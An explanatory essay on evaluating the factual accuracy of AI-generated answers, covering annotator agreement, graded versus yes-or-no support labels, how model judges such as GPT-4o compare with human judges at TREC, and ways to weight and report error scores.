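Using more annotators will correct most accidental mistakes. Suppose each annotator has a 20% chance of mislabelling a claim, independently of the others. The majority of five annotators will be wrong about 6% of the time, and the majority of eleven about 1%.

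Adding annotators won't fix different readings of the labels. Suppose 60% of annotators think that "the trial enrolled 20,000 patients" deserves "partial" because the true figure is 20,114, and 40% think it deserves "full". With enough annotators, the majority label will nearly always be "partial", and the average score will settle at 0.7 if "partial" counts as half. Both results will look very reliable, but they only measure the mix of opinions among the people hired. If another research team happens to recruit people who split 40 to 60, its majority label will be "full".

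The usual statistics don't distinguish a rater's harshness about one kind of flaw from careless slips. Li, Zhao and colleagues describe each score as the sum of an overall average, an item effect, a rater effect and a leftover error. The rater effect captures harshness about everything, but a rater who is harsh only about omissions marks down only some items, so most of that harshness goes into the leftover error, along with the slips.

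Researchers can estimate how much disagreement is noise by having people label the same items twice. Tang, Fabbri and colleagues asked 43 of their workers to redo 860 ratings after a week, without warning them beforehand. On the five-point scale, ratings changed by an average of 0.92 points. Picking both ratings at random would give an average change of 1.6, so the workers were far from consistent with themselves, and much of the disagreement between them was probably noise.

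They also found some sign that workers consistently used the five-point scale differently. For each pair of workers, they compared the parts of the scale that each had used. The overlap was 88% on XSum but only 67% on CNN/DailyMail, so some workers seem to have treated a 3 as a bad score while others treated it as an ordinary one.

Annotators can still interpret a criterion differently when there are only two labels. In *Autorubric* (2026), a second round of annotation covered 50 items that already had a yes-or-no label for factual accuracy. Kappa was 0.622, and the disagreements were typically about whether an omission counts as a factual gap. This disagreement about the rule would arise with any number of levels. Criteria such as helpfulness had higher coefficients (0.777), but the study uses quadratic weights for its ordered scales and none for its binary ones, so the figures aren't comparable.

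Discussion between annotators can remove both kinds of disagreement. If one annotator points out a sentence that the other missed, the new label is better, and a third person would probably agree with it. But if they settle on how to treat rounding, they will agree with each other from then on, while a new annotator may not. Agreement after discussion, as on FaithBench, therefore probably overstates how well new annotators would do with the same instructions.

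Reading the disagreements, as well as counting them, helps show how to reduce them. If the 10 claims that A called "full" and B called "partial" all contain rounded numbers, one sentence about rounding in the instructions could remove all 10 disagreements. Kappa on the three-level scale would then rise from 0.46 to 0.62 if the rule requires "full" for such claims, or to 0.67 if it requires "partial". If the 10 claims have nothing in common, a third annotator is probably a better use of the money.

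## Can language models acting as judges use graded labels?

Researchers now test models on more output than people can label. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* used Gemini 2.5 Pro to grade about 4.5 million short answers. Even at ten seconds each, grading them would take one person six years of full-time work. OpenAI's error rates and most claim-by-claim scores also come from model judges. Graded labels therefore have limited practical use unless models can assign them.

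Model judges have misused a middle level, both by putting too many claims in it and by hardly using it.

### Full, partial and no support at TREC 2024

*Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-4o with human judges on 45 systems' answers to 36 questions. The questions came from Bing's search logs, and the systems had to cite passages for the sentences in their answers. NIST, the American standards agency that runs TREC, trained the human judges.

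A judge read one sentence and the first passage cited in it, then chose full, partial or no support, depending on whether the passage backed all, some or none of the sentence. A sentence without a citation automatically counted as unsupported.

Each sentence scores 1 for full support, 0.5 for partial support and 0 for none. Weighted precision is the average score of the cited sentences, and weighted recall is the average score of all sentences. An answer with one fully supported sentence, one partially supported sentence and one sentence without a citation has a weighted precision of 1.5/2 = 0.75 and a weighted recall of 1.5/3 = 0.5.

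For 22 of the questions, the human judges worked from scratch, without seeing GPT-4o's labels. The humans and GPT-4o gave the same label in 56% of 6,742 judgements. The table shows every combination as a percentage of the total (four of the nine figures come from subtracting the others from the published totals):

| | GPT-4o: full | GPT-4o: partial | GPT-4o: none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human: full | 30.4 | 8.9 | 1.5 |
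| Human: partial | 9.8 | 11.9 | 2.8 |
| Human: none | 5.9 | 15.1 | 13.7 |

Kappa is only about 0.33. In more than four-fifths of the disagreements, one of the two judges had chosen "partial".

In the largest group of disagreements, 15% of all sentences, GPT-4o chose "partial" and the human chose "none". For example, one answer claimed that Taylor Swift became less naive and more discerning in her romantic choices as she matured. The cited passage only quoted a source who said, after one breakup, that she was now "way less naive". Thakur and colleagues found that GPT-4o sometimes chose "partial" just because the passage had a similar theme.

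GPT-4o's "partial" labels therefore poorly predicted the human labels. The humans judged 42% of the sentences with that label unsupported, 33% partially supported and 25% fully supported. They agreed with 66% of GPT-4o's "full" labels and 76% of its "none" labels.

Using GPT-4o's labels instead of the humans' lowers the measured error rate, and the size of the drop depends on how an analyst merges the levels. If "partial" counts as an error, the rate falls from 59% to 54%. If "partial" counts as support, it falls from 35% to 18%.

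The choice of judge mattered much less for ranking the systems. Kendall's tau, which compares two rankings, was above 0.79, so the humans and GPT-4o put about nine in ten pairs of systems in the same order. GPT-4o gave higher scores than the humans overall, but the difference was similar for most systems. A developer could therefore use GPT-4o to choose between two systems, but shouldn't publish its average score as the share of supported sentences.

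### When people edit the model's labels

For the other 14 questions, the human judges saw GPT-4o's label before choosing their own. Exact agreement rose to 72%.

That figure may overstate how well GPT-4o labels sentences, because the human labels were no longer independent of GPT-4o's. An unsure judge has little reason to overrule a label that looks defensible, and "partial" usually looks defensible. Consistent with this, the humans kept 59% of GPT-4o's "partial" labels, whereas humans labeling from scratch had matched only 33% of them. The increases for "full" (66% to 76%) and "none" (76% to 84%) were much smaller.

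The two sets contained different questions, so the second may have been easier. But easier questions would probably also have reduced the most blatant disagreements, in which GPT-4o chose "full" and the human chose "none", and these were about as common in both sets (5.9% and 6.3%).

Seeing a label can also make people more accurate. Thakur and colleagues found that human judges sometimes overlooked a supporting statement in the middle or at the end of a passage, and a "full" label from GPT-4o might have made them look again. The study can't separate this benefit from undue influence, because people didn't label any question both with and without seeing GPT-4o's label.

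To find out who was right, the researchers had another person judge 537 of the disagreements from scratch. Where the original human judge had also worked from scratch, the new judge agreed with GPT-4o 51% of the time and with the original judge 31% of the time. In the remaining 18%, the new judge chose the label neither had used. So some of the 44% disagreement came from human mistakes.

However, this was only one person's judgement, and each judge seems to have favoured a different label. In the sample of disagreements, GPT-4o chose "partial" about half the time, the original human judges chose "none" 47% of the time, and the new judge chose "full" 50% of the time. The study also has no figure for how often two people labelling ordinary sentences from scratch would agree, so it's hard to say whether 56% is low.

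A second model, Llama 3.1 405B, also judged the disagreements and agreed with GPT-4o fairly well (kappa of 0.60 for the from-scratch questions). This is weak evidence that GPT-4o was right, because Llama had the same instructions and chose "partial" about as often, so the two models may share a bias.

### The 2025 round

TREC kept the three levels and the weights in 2025 but switched the model judge to GPT-OSS 120B, an open model from OpenAI. In *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track*, Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues (2026) again found that the model and the human judges ranked whole systems similarly, with more variation on individual questions. They call the model a reliable substitute for human judges for comparing systems.

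The same round included a test of whether answers contained the vital facts on a list. An answer earned credit for facts it fully supported, but none for facts it partly supported. NIST's human judges and GPT-4.1 used the same lists to judge answers from 20 systems. The systems' average score was about 0.25 with the human judges and 0.34 with GPT-4.1, and every system scored higher with GPT-4.1. Even when partial support earns no credit, a lenient judge can raise scores by labeling partly supported facts as fully supported.

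Some scores now mix human and model labels. *Overview of the TREC 2025 RAGTIME Track* (2026) describes a test in which a model filled gaps in the human labels for sentence support. The organisers acknowledge that the resulting noise affects their score for how many required facts a report covers.

### Judges that avoid the middle levels

GPT-4o used "partial" more than people did, but some newer models hardly use middle levels. In a test from May 2026, five model configurations each labelled 1,000 claims that users had submitted to a fact-checking website:

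| Label | Gemini 3 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro with web search | GPT-5.4 | Sonar Pro | Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 54% | 52% | 42% | 35% | 38% |
| Mostly True | 3% | 4% | 16% | 23% | 26% |
| Misleading | 3% | 9% | 12% | 16% | 19% |
| False | 40% | 35% | 30% | 26% | 17% |

All five gave the same label to 328 claims. They labeled 204 of these True, 120 False, 4 Misleading and none Mostly True. The version of alpha that accounts for the order of the levels was 0.639.

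Low agreement on Mostly True doesn't by itself show that models can't recognise a mostly true claim, because the judges can't agree unanimously on a level more often than any one of them uses it. Gemini 3 Pro used each middle level for about 30 claims, so at most about 30 claims could be unanimously Mostly True, and about 30 unanimously Misleading. The equivalent limits were about 350 for True and 170 for False. Agreement on the middle levels was low even relative to these limits, but two of the five judges were versions of Gemini, which made a unanimous middle label especially unlikely.

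The judges may disagree less about the facts than about where to put the boundary between True and Mostly True. Individual judges labelled between 35% and 54% of claims True. When Mostly True is merged with True, the share is 56% to 58% for four judges and 64% for Claude. Gemini 3 Pro probably calls many claims True that Sonar Pro would call Mostly True. However, similar totals don't show that the judges agreed about the same claims. For 211 claims, at least one judge chose True while another chose False.

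Some of those conflicts may have arisen because two configurations could search the web, while the other three relied on what they had learned in training, which is a disadvantage with recent news. The instructions also didn't define any of the four labels, so each model had to interpret "Misleading" without guidance, including whether it covers a literally true claim with a serious omission.

The test had no human labels, so it doesn't show whether Claude's heavy use of the middle levels was more accurate than Gemini's near-binary labelling. The author's company sells fact-checking, so it has a commercial interest in evidence that a single chatbot's verdict is unreliable.

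A middle label may be useful to a model judge even if it doesn't count toward the score. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, the judge could label a short answer "partially" if it was correct but more or less specific than the reference. The researchers found in early tests that this label made the judge's grading more stable. They left the label out of their scores because they considered any weight for it subjective.

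The study's two model judges agreed on 98.2% of answers, but partial answers were too rare to affect that figure much. Fewer than 5% of all answers in the study were labelled "partially" or "other". If the sample was similar, the judges could have disagreed about a third of such answers and still agreed on more than 98% of the total.

### Two, three and five levels

Several studies have tested how well models match fact-checkers' ratings on scales of different lengths. Sahitaj, Maab and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automated Fact-Checking of Real-World Claims*, gave Llama models 17,856 claims that PolitiFact had rated. They merged Pants on Fire with False to get five levels, then merged those into three and two. These are the results for the best model, Llama 3.3 70B, with web search results as evidence:

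| Levels | Accuracy | Accuracy of random guessing | Corrected for guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 73.4% | 50.1% | 0.47 |
| 3 | 58.9% | 37.1% | 0.35 |
| 5 | 40.5% | 21.3% | 0.24 |

The random guesser uses each label as often as PolitiFact did, and the last column corrects for chance in the same way as kappa.

The model's scores fall as the number of levels grows, even after correcting for chance, but a judge of constant ability would produce the same pattern. Suppose 100 claims are spread evenly over five levels. A judge gets 8 of the 20 claims at each level exactly right and misses the rest by one level, equally often in each direction where both are possible. Its accuracy is 40%. If an analyst then merges the top three levels and the bottom two, as Sahitaj and colleagues did, only 12 of the 60 mistakes cross the boundary between the two groups, and accuracy rises to 88%. Kappa, which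 corrects for chance, rises from 0.25 to 0.75, so the correction doesn't remove the effect of the number of levels.

Llama's accuracy on the two-level scale was well below 88%, so many of its wrong answers on the five-level scale were probably off by more than one level. To find out whether the extra levels made its judgement worse, researchers would have to merge its five-level answers into two levels and compare them with the answers it gave when it had only two options. They can't do this with the overall scores that Sahitaj and colleagues published. Sahitaj and colleagues found no measurable difference in the quality of the model's written explanations across the three scales.

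The same model can look much better on a measure that accounts for how far its labels are from the correct ones. *FACT5* (Chowdhury, Fang and Muresan, 2025) tested two models on 150 statements with five levels of truth, taken from PolitiFact and three other fact-checkers. The models could also answer "unverifiable". On Gemini 1.5 Flash's first attempts, weighted kappa was 0.68, while balanced accuracy was only 0.25. Weighted kappa gives partial credit for near misses and leaves out the 49 statements that Gemini called unverifiable, whereas balanced accuracy gives no credit for either.

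The second model, Mistral 7B, made three attempts at each statement, and the researchers kept the one closest to the fact-checkers' rating. A user couldn't do this without already knowing the answer, so the results are flattering. Even so, Mistral got only 22% of the Half True statements right:

| Fact-checkers' rating | Exactly right | Most common answer |
|---|---|---|
| True | 22% | Mostly True (44%) |
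| Mostly True | 63% | Mostly True (63%) |
| Half True | 22% | Mostly True (40%) |
| Mostly False | 52% | Mostly False (52%) |
| False | 45% | Mostly False (48%) |

Mistral did no better on plainly true statements than on half-true ones. It tended to assign the two "mostly" levels, which explains some of its apparent success with them. Gemini 3 Pro showed nearly the opposite tendency, so a claim's label can depend as much on which levels a judge tends to assign as on the claim itself. Most ratings had only 27 statements, so the percentages are uncertain.

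Extra labels may cause less trouble if they name the kind of error instead of its degree. *Natural Language Inference Fine-tuning for Scientific Hallucination Detection* (Schopf, Vladika and colleagues, 2025) describes an entry in a contest to check model-written claims about scientific papers. One part had three labels, and the other had eight, including "numeric error", "entity error" and "missing information". A small model they trained on the contest's data had an F1 score of 0.57 with three labels and 0.50 with eight. That is a modest drop for five extra labels, though the two parts used separate test sets.

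### Instructions and examples

A judge's instructions can change the rule it applies without making it more accurate. Schopf and colleagues told another model, DeepSeek-R1, to split each claim into smaller claims, judge those separately and combine the results. Its F1 score fell from 0.49 to 0.44. The model then tended to reject a whole claim if one minor detail lacked support, while the human annotators seemed to accept claims that were right overall. All the models scored low, partly because the test contained only claims on which an expert and a model had initially disagreed.

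Model judges also disagree with human annotators when the labels are binary. In *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026), three model judges labelled claims as supported or unsupported and agreed with two human annotators on between 80% and 95% of them. One annotator labelled 102 claims, and GPT-5.2 rejected 12 that the annotator had accepted. The researchers think it applied their "overstated" criterion more strictly to borderline claims. With a middle level, some of those 12 might instead have been disagreements between "full" and "partial".

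Worked examples help in some cases, as the counter-examples did in the Korean short-answer test. Those counter-examples targeted a mistake the researchers had already noticed.

A few general examples may not be enough to make a model's scores agree with those of human raters. *Unjamming Deferrals* (2026) tested a chatbot that answers students' questions about policy, and used GPT-5.4, given three examples, to score the answers from 0 to 2. GPT-5.4's weighted kappa with human raters was 0.40 for grounding in the source and 0.14 for correctness. The paper did not compare these results with scoring without the examples, so the examples may still have helped.

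Most of the disagreement in that study does not show up in the average scores. For groundedness, GPT-5.4 averaged 1.67 and the humans averaged 1.63, but a developer who compared only these averages would have little idea how often the judge gave an individual answer the wrong score.

If a judge's labels still don't match people's after better instructions, an analyst can adjust its totals. People first label a sample of the same claims from scratch, which gives a table comparing their labels with the judge's, like the one for TREC 2024. Suppose GPT-4o labelled a new system's sentences 50% full, 40% partial and 10% none. If people's labels differed from GPT-4o's in the same proportions as at TREC, people would call about 31% of the sentences unsupported, three times GPT-4o's figure. The adjustment is only reliable if the new sentences resemble the ones used for the table, and it doesn't identify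 which "partial" labels are wrong.

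## Can several yes-or-no questions replace one scale?

An alternative to a graded scale is to ask about each possible flaw separately:

- Is the claim literally correct?
- Is it precise enough for this reader?
- Is it likely to leave the reader with a false belief?
- Is it important to what the reader wants to know?

Suppose the reader wants to know whether tarvexin works and is safe. An annotator might answer like this:

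| Claim | Literally correct? | Precise enough? | Likely to mislead? | Important? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compared with a placebo | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Taken by injection | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| 20,000 patients | No | Yes | No | No |
| Spain and Italy, 2019 to 2022 | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Halved heart attacks | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Most had no side effects | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

A three-level scale could give the last four claims the same "partial" label, but here each has a different set of answers. The rounded number is harmless, while the two claims that are literally correct are the ones most likely to hurt someone. (The claim about side effects gets a "no" for precision because "most" could mean 51% or 99%.)

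The questions also don't record how much of a claim is wrong. Three of the four pieces of information in the claim about places and dates are right, but it has the same answers as the injection claim. To capture this difference, annotators would have to split the claim first or mark the wrong words.

### Seven ratings for each statement

Soprano, Roitero and colleagues (2021) tested a version of this idea with graded answers in *The Many Dimensions of Truthfulness*. They reused the 180 political statements from the earlier comparison of three, six and 101 levels, and again had ten American crowd workers judge each one. Workers rated a statement's overall truthfulness, then said how far they agreed that it was correct, neutral, comprehensible, precise, complete and informative, and that the speaker was trustworthy. Each answer had five levels, from "completely disagree" (−2) to "completely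 agree" (+2).

Asking separate questions did not produce consistent answers. Alpha was between 0.02 and 0.08, no better than on the single truth scales in the earlier study. Workers also tended to agree with the descriptions, even for false statements. Anyone who writes yes-or-no questions should probably make "yes" the good answer for some and the bad answer for others.

The researchers conclude that the seven dimensions are independent and that none is redundant. Precision and completeness do seem to differ from overall truthfulness. In a statistical model of the overall rating, correctness explained about 23% of the variation, completeness 0.1% and precision none. Once correctness was in the model, the overall rating barely reflected whether workers thought a statement told only part of the story, which is a good reason to ask about omissions separately.

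But noise weakens correlations, as in the earlier study, so the dimensions may be less independent than they look. With alphas this low, the average of ten ratings has a reliability of about 0.17 to 0.47. Average ratings for precision and completeness had rank correlations with overall truthfulness of 0.43 and 0.53 for the American statements, and 0.30 and 0.42 for the Australian ones. Noise could explain much of why these correlations are below 1.

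The strongest correlation, 0.86, was between average ratings for correctness and overall truthfulness on the American statements. Both averages had reliabilities below 0.5, so they shouldn't correlate that strongly unless shared errors inflate the correlation. The same ten people answered both questions, so a worker who disliked a statement may have marked it down on both.

The fact-checkers had rated only overall truthfulness, so nobody could check whether the workers were right about precision or completeness. The workers' average ratings for overall truthfulness rose with the fact-checkers' ratings. Soprano and colleagues tried to improve the match by combining the workers' ratings on different dimensions, but this didn't help, even with weights fitted to the fact-checkers' ratings. This is evidence against using the extra questions to produce a better truth score, but not against using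 them to find out what is wrong with a statement.

### Labels for importance

Niwa and colleagues gave each claim an importance label with three possible values. A claim is "main" if it would stand on its own as a full or partial answer to the user's question, even if it is false. It is "sub" if it only adds related information, and "irrelevant" if it does neither. If someone asks whether calling an ambulance in Japan is free, "calling an ambulance is generally free" is main, "treatment at the hospital may incur a fee" is sub, and "fire engines in Japan are red" is irrelevant.

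Annotators seem to find this label easy. When two more annotators relabelled 50 of the claims, both matched the original importance label on 96% and the original factuality label on 94%. The researchers give no agreement coefficient, but if all three sets of importance labels were assigned at random in the full dataset's proportions, they would match on only about 30% of claims. The factuality figure is probably inflated, because the new annotators received the passage that had decided the original label and didn't have to search for evidence.

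Weighting claims by importance hardly changes the error rate in this dataset. Among claims with a definite verdict, 21.9% of main claims and 21.6% of sub claims were false. Counting main claims three times as much as sub claims and excluding irrelevant claims raises the error rate from 21.2% to 21.7%.

The same weights do change which model looks like the best fact-checker. Niwa and colleagues had six models label the claims, and all six were less accurate on main claims than on sub claims. These are the four best when each model could read the web page that the annotators had cited. The last column applies the weights of 3, 1 and 0 to the published accuracies:

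| Model | All claims | Main claims only | Weighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 74.6% | 67.0% | 71.5% |
| LLM-jp-4 | 74.1% | 71.0% | 72.6% |
| GPT-5.1 | 74.1% | 70.7% | 72.5% |
| Qwen3-Swallow | 74.1% | 69.7% | 72.3% |

Claude falls from first place to fourth. The differences in the first and last columns are small, and those in the first column could easily be due to chance. Claude trails GPT-5.1 on main claims by a statistically significant margin.

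A claim's importance can matter more when one wrong fact spoils an answer. Wanner and colleagues had GPT-4o label claims as vital, okay or less important to the question. For questions with a single answer, falsifying the key fact lowered the share of all claims that were supported from 83% to 77%, but the share of vital claims that were supported fell from 73% to 49%. Checking for at least one unsupported vital claim flagged 90% of the altered answers, but also 45% of the unaltered ones.

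The labels helped much less with open-ended requests, such as for a biography. Falsifying a key fact in those answers lowered the vital share only from 83% to 75%, while the share for all claims fell from 84% to 79%. GPT-4o had called about 11 of 29 claims vital, compared with 4 of 22 for single-answer questions. In a biography, it isn't obvious whether a person's birthplace matters more than their job. GPT-4o also wrote the answers, altered them and checked them, so the study doesn't show whether people would agree about which claims are vital.

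*MAD-Fact* (2025) has several strong models answer the same question and gives a claim more weight the more answers it appears in. This avoids the expense of human raters, but it measures how common a fact is in model answers, not how much readers need it. If most of the answers left out tarvexin's liver damage, the most important fact in the record would get a low weight.

Importance to the question also differs from severity. Suppose the user asked only where the trial took place, and the model added that most patients had no side effects. The added claim is "sub" under Niwa and colleagues' definitions, but it could do harm. Annotators need a separate question to record harm.

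### From answers to a score

A developer comparing two models eventually needs a number, or at least a ranking. One way to get there is a decision tree, like VeriGray's, in which each answer determines the next question. For example:

1. Is the claim likely to leave the reader with a false belief? If not, label it "acceptable".
2. If so, is the false belief about something important? If not, label it "minor". If so, label it "serious".

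For tarvexin, the placebo claim and the rounded number are acceptable, the injection claim and the places and dates are minor, and the other two are serious. An annotator gives 10 answers instead of 24 because the tree skips questions that can't affect the label.

The result is again a three-level scale, but each level now has a definite meaning. The order of the questions matters a lot, because a tree that began with "Is the claim literally correct?" and accepted every "yes" would approve both serious claims. A tree also doesn't record answers to the questions it skips, so an analyst can't apply a different rule later.

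Another way is to count the errors at each level of severity and give each level a weight. Translation researchers do this with Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), in which an annotator marks every error in a translation and records its type and severity. In the version that Freitag, Foster and colleagues used in *Experts, Errors, and Context* (2021), most minor errors cost 1 point and most major ones cost 5. Applied to claims, the formula would be:

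Penalty per 1,000 claims = 1,000 × (w₁n₁ + w₂n₂ + …) / N

Here n₁ is the number of errors at the first level of severity, w₁ is the weight of each, and N is the total number of claims.

Chatbots A and B from the earlier example each made 100 errors in 1,000 claims, of which 5 of A's and 50 of B's could harm a patient. If harmful errors cost 5 points and the rest cost 1, A's penalty is 5 × 5 + 95 × 1 = 120, and B's is 50 × 5 + 50 × 1 = 300. Now add chatbot C, which makes only 55 errors, 20 of them harmful:

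| Weight of a harmful error | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 55 |
| 3 | 110 | 200 | 95 |
| 5 | 120 | 300 | 135 |
| 10 | 145 | 550 | 235 |

With a weight of 1, the penalty is the binary error count, and C looks nearly twice as good as A. A overtakes C when a harmful error counts more than four times as much as a harmless one. Annotators could agree about every error and still disagree about which chatbot is better, because the ranking depends on how many wrong place names they consider as bad as one wrong dose.

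Freitag and colleagues chose their weight of 5 after looking at how stable the ranking of translation systems was under different weights. Stability is a sensible test of a measurement, but it doesn't show that readers find a major error five times as bad as a minor one. Wanner and colleagues leave the weights open, and suggest that they should follow users' preferences and might depend on the type of question. Whoever chooses the weights should also publish the count at each level, so that readers who disagree can calculate their own score.

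### Do people agree more about yes-or-no items?

Checklists are now a common way to evaluate long answers. For *HealthBench* (Arora, Wei and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI had physicians write more than 48,000 criteria for 5,000 health conversations, such as whether an answer mentions a particular warning sign. A model judge decides whether the answer meets each criterion, which is worth between −10 and 10 points. The judge agreed with physicians about as well as physicians agreed with each other. This suggests that a model can apply such a checklist. It doesn't show that yes-or-no items are better than a scale, because the physicians didn't also rate the answers on a scale.

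Two studies that compared the formats found some advantage for checklists. In *TICKing All the Boxes* (2024), Cook, Rocktäschel and colleagues had a model write a checklist for each instruction. A model judge exactly matched human preferences 46.4% of the time when it scored answers directly and 52.2% when it used the checklists. When people scored with the checklists beside them, agreement between them rose from 0.194 to 0.256, which is still low. In *CheckEval* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025), agreement between different model judges rose by 0.45 on average when yes-or-no questions replaced ratings.

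Some of that improvement may come from the number of questions rather than their yes-or-no form. Averaging the answers to ten related questions reduces noise in the same way as averaging ten annotators' ratings. If each question has a reliability of 0.2, the total of ten has a reliability of about 0.71. This works only if the questions measure the same quality, as ten questions about fluency might. Questions about whether a claim is literally correct and whether it misleads measure different qualities, so adding up the answers wouldn't help in the same way.

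These studies are mostly about whether an answer is good or follows instructions, which may be quite different from judging whether a claim is true. Yes-or-no questions also need clear definitions, especially "Is the claim precise enough?"

### The cost of more questions

Extra questions may take little time if the annotator has already found the evidence. In Soprano and colleagues' study, workers spent an average of 85 seconds rating overall truthfulness, including the search for a web page to support their rating. The times for the seven dimensions range from 3 seconds for correctness to 9.4 for informativeness and add up to 43 seconds. But they rise by about a second per question, in exactly the order workers saw the questions, so they may be running totals. In that case, each answer took only about a second.

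An annotator can't check a claim for omissions in one second, or even in seven. After confirming that most patients had no side effects, the annotator must still read the rest of the record to find the liver damage that the claim leaves out. Judging whether such a claim is misleading could easily take longer than judging whether it is literally true.

The extra questions don't seem to have made more workers quit. About 29% of those who started the task completed it, compared with 25% to 35% in the earlier study, where workers gave one rating per statement.

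The answers also depend on each other. A false claim nearly always leaves the reader with a false belief, so subtracting a point for each bad answer counts the same error twice. The injection claim would lose two points and "halved heart attacks" only one, although the heart attack claim matters more to the reader. A decision tree avoids this by counting each claim once.

Agreement can look worse simply because there are more answers to compare. If two annotators agree on 90% of claims for each of four questions, and their disagreements are unrelated, they will agree on all four questions for only 66% of claims. Reporting agreement for each question is better, and it also shows which questions need clearer instructions.

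### Publishing both rules

Anyone who already has three-level labels can instead publish the results under both the strict and the lenient rule. This is much less work because it needs no new annotation and no weights. For the tarvexin answer, they would report that between 17% and 83% of the claims are supported. *Beyond Precision* (2026) similarly scores models twice, first treating all the reference facts as equally important and then giving them different levels of importance.

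Publishing both figures can sometimes settle a comparison without anyone having to decide what partial support is worth. Let F be the share of a model's claims with full support, P the share with partial support, and c the credit for partial support, from 0 to 1. Then:

Score = F + cP = (1 − c) × F + c × (F + P)

F is the strict score and F + P is the lenient one, so every possible score is a weighted average of the two. If one model is ahead under both rules, it is ahead for any value of c. On FaithBench, GPT-4o had fewer flawed summaries than Llama 3.1 70B whether or not "questionable" summaries counted as flawed, so no amount of credit for them would reverse the order. If the order of two models differs between the rules, their ranking depends on c, and readers should know that.

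A wide gap between the two figures shows that many claims are in the middle, but not why they are there. In the medical answers that quoted clinical guidelines, the problem was mostly short quotations. It took further checking to learn this, and separate yes-or-no questions might have shown it sooner.

Both figures can also leave out the same errors. For example, "most patients had no side effects" gets the top label under WiCE's definitions, so it counts as supported under either rule. Asking whether the claim is likely to mislead would reveal the problem, so that may be the most useful question to add if there is only time for one.
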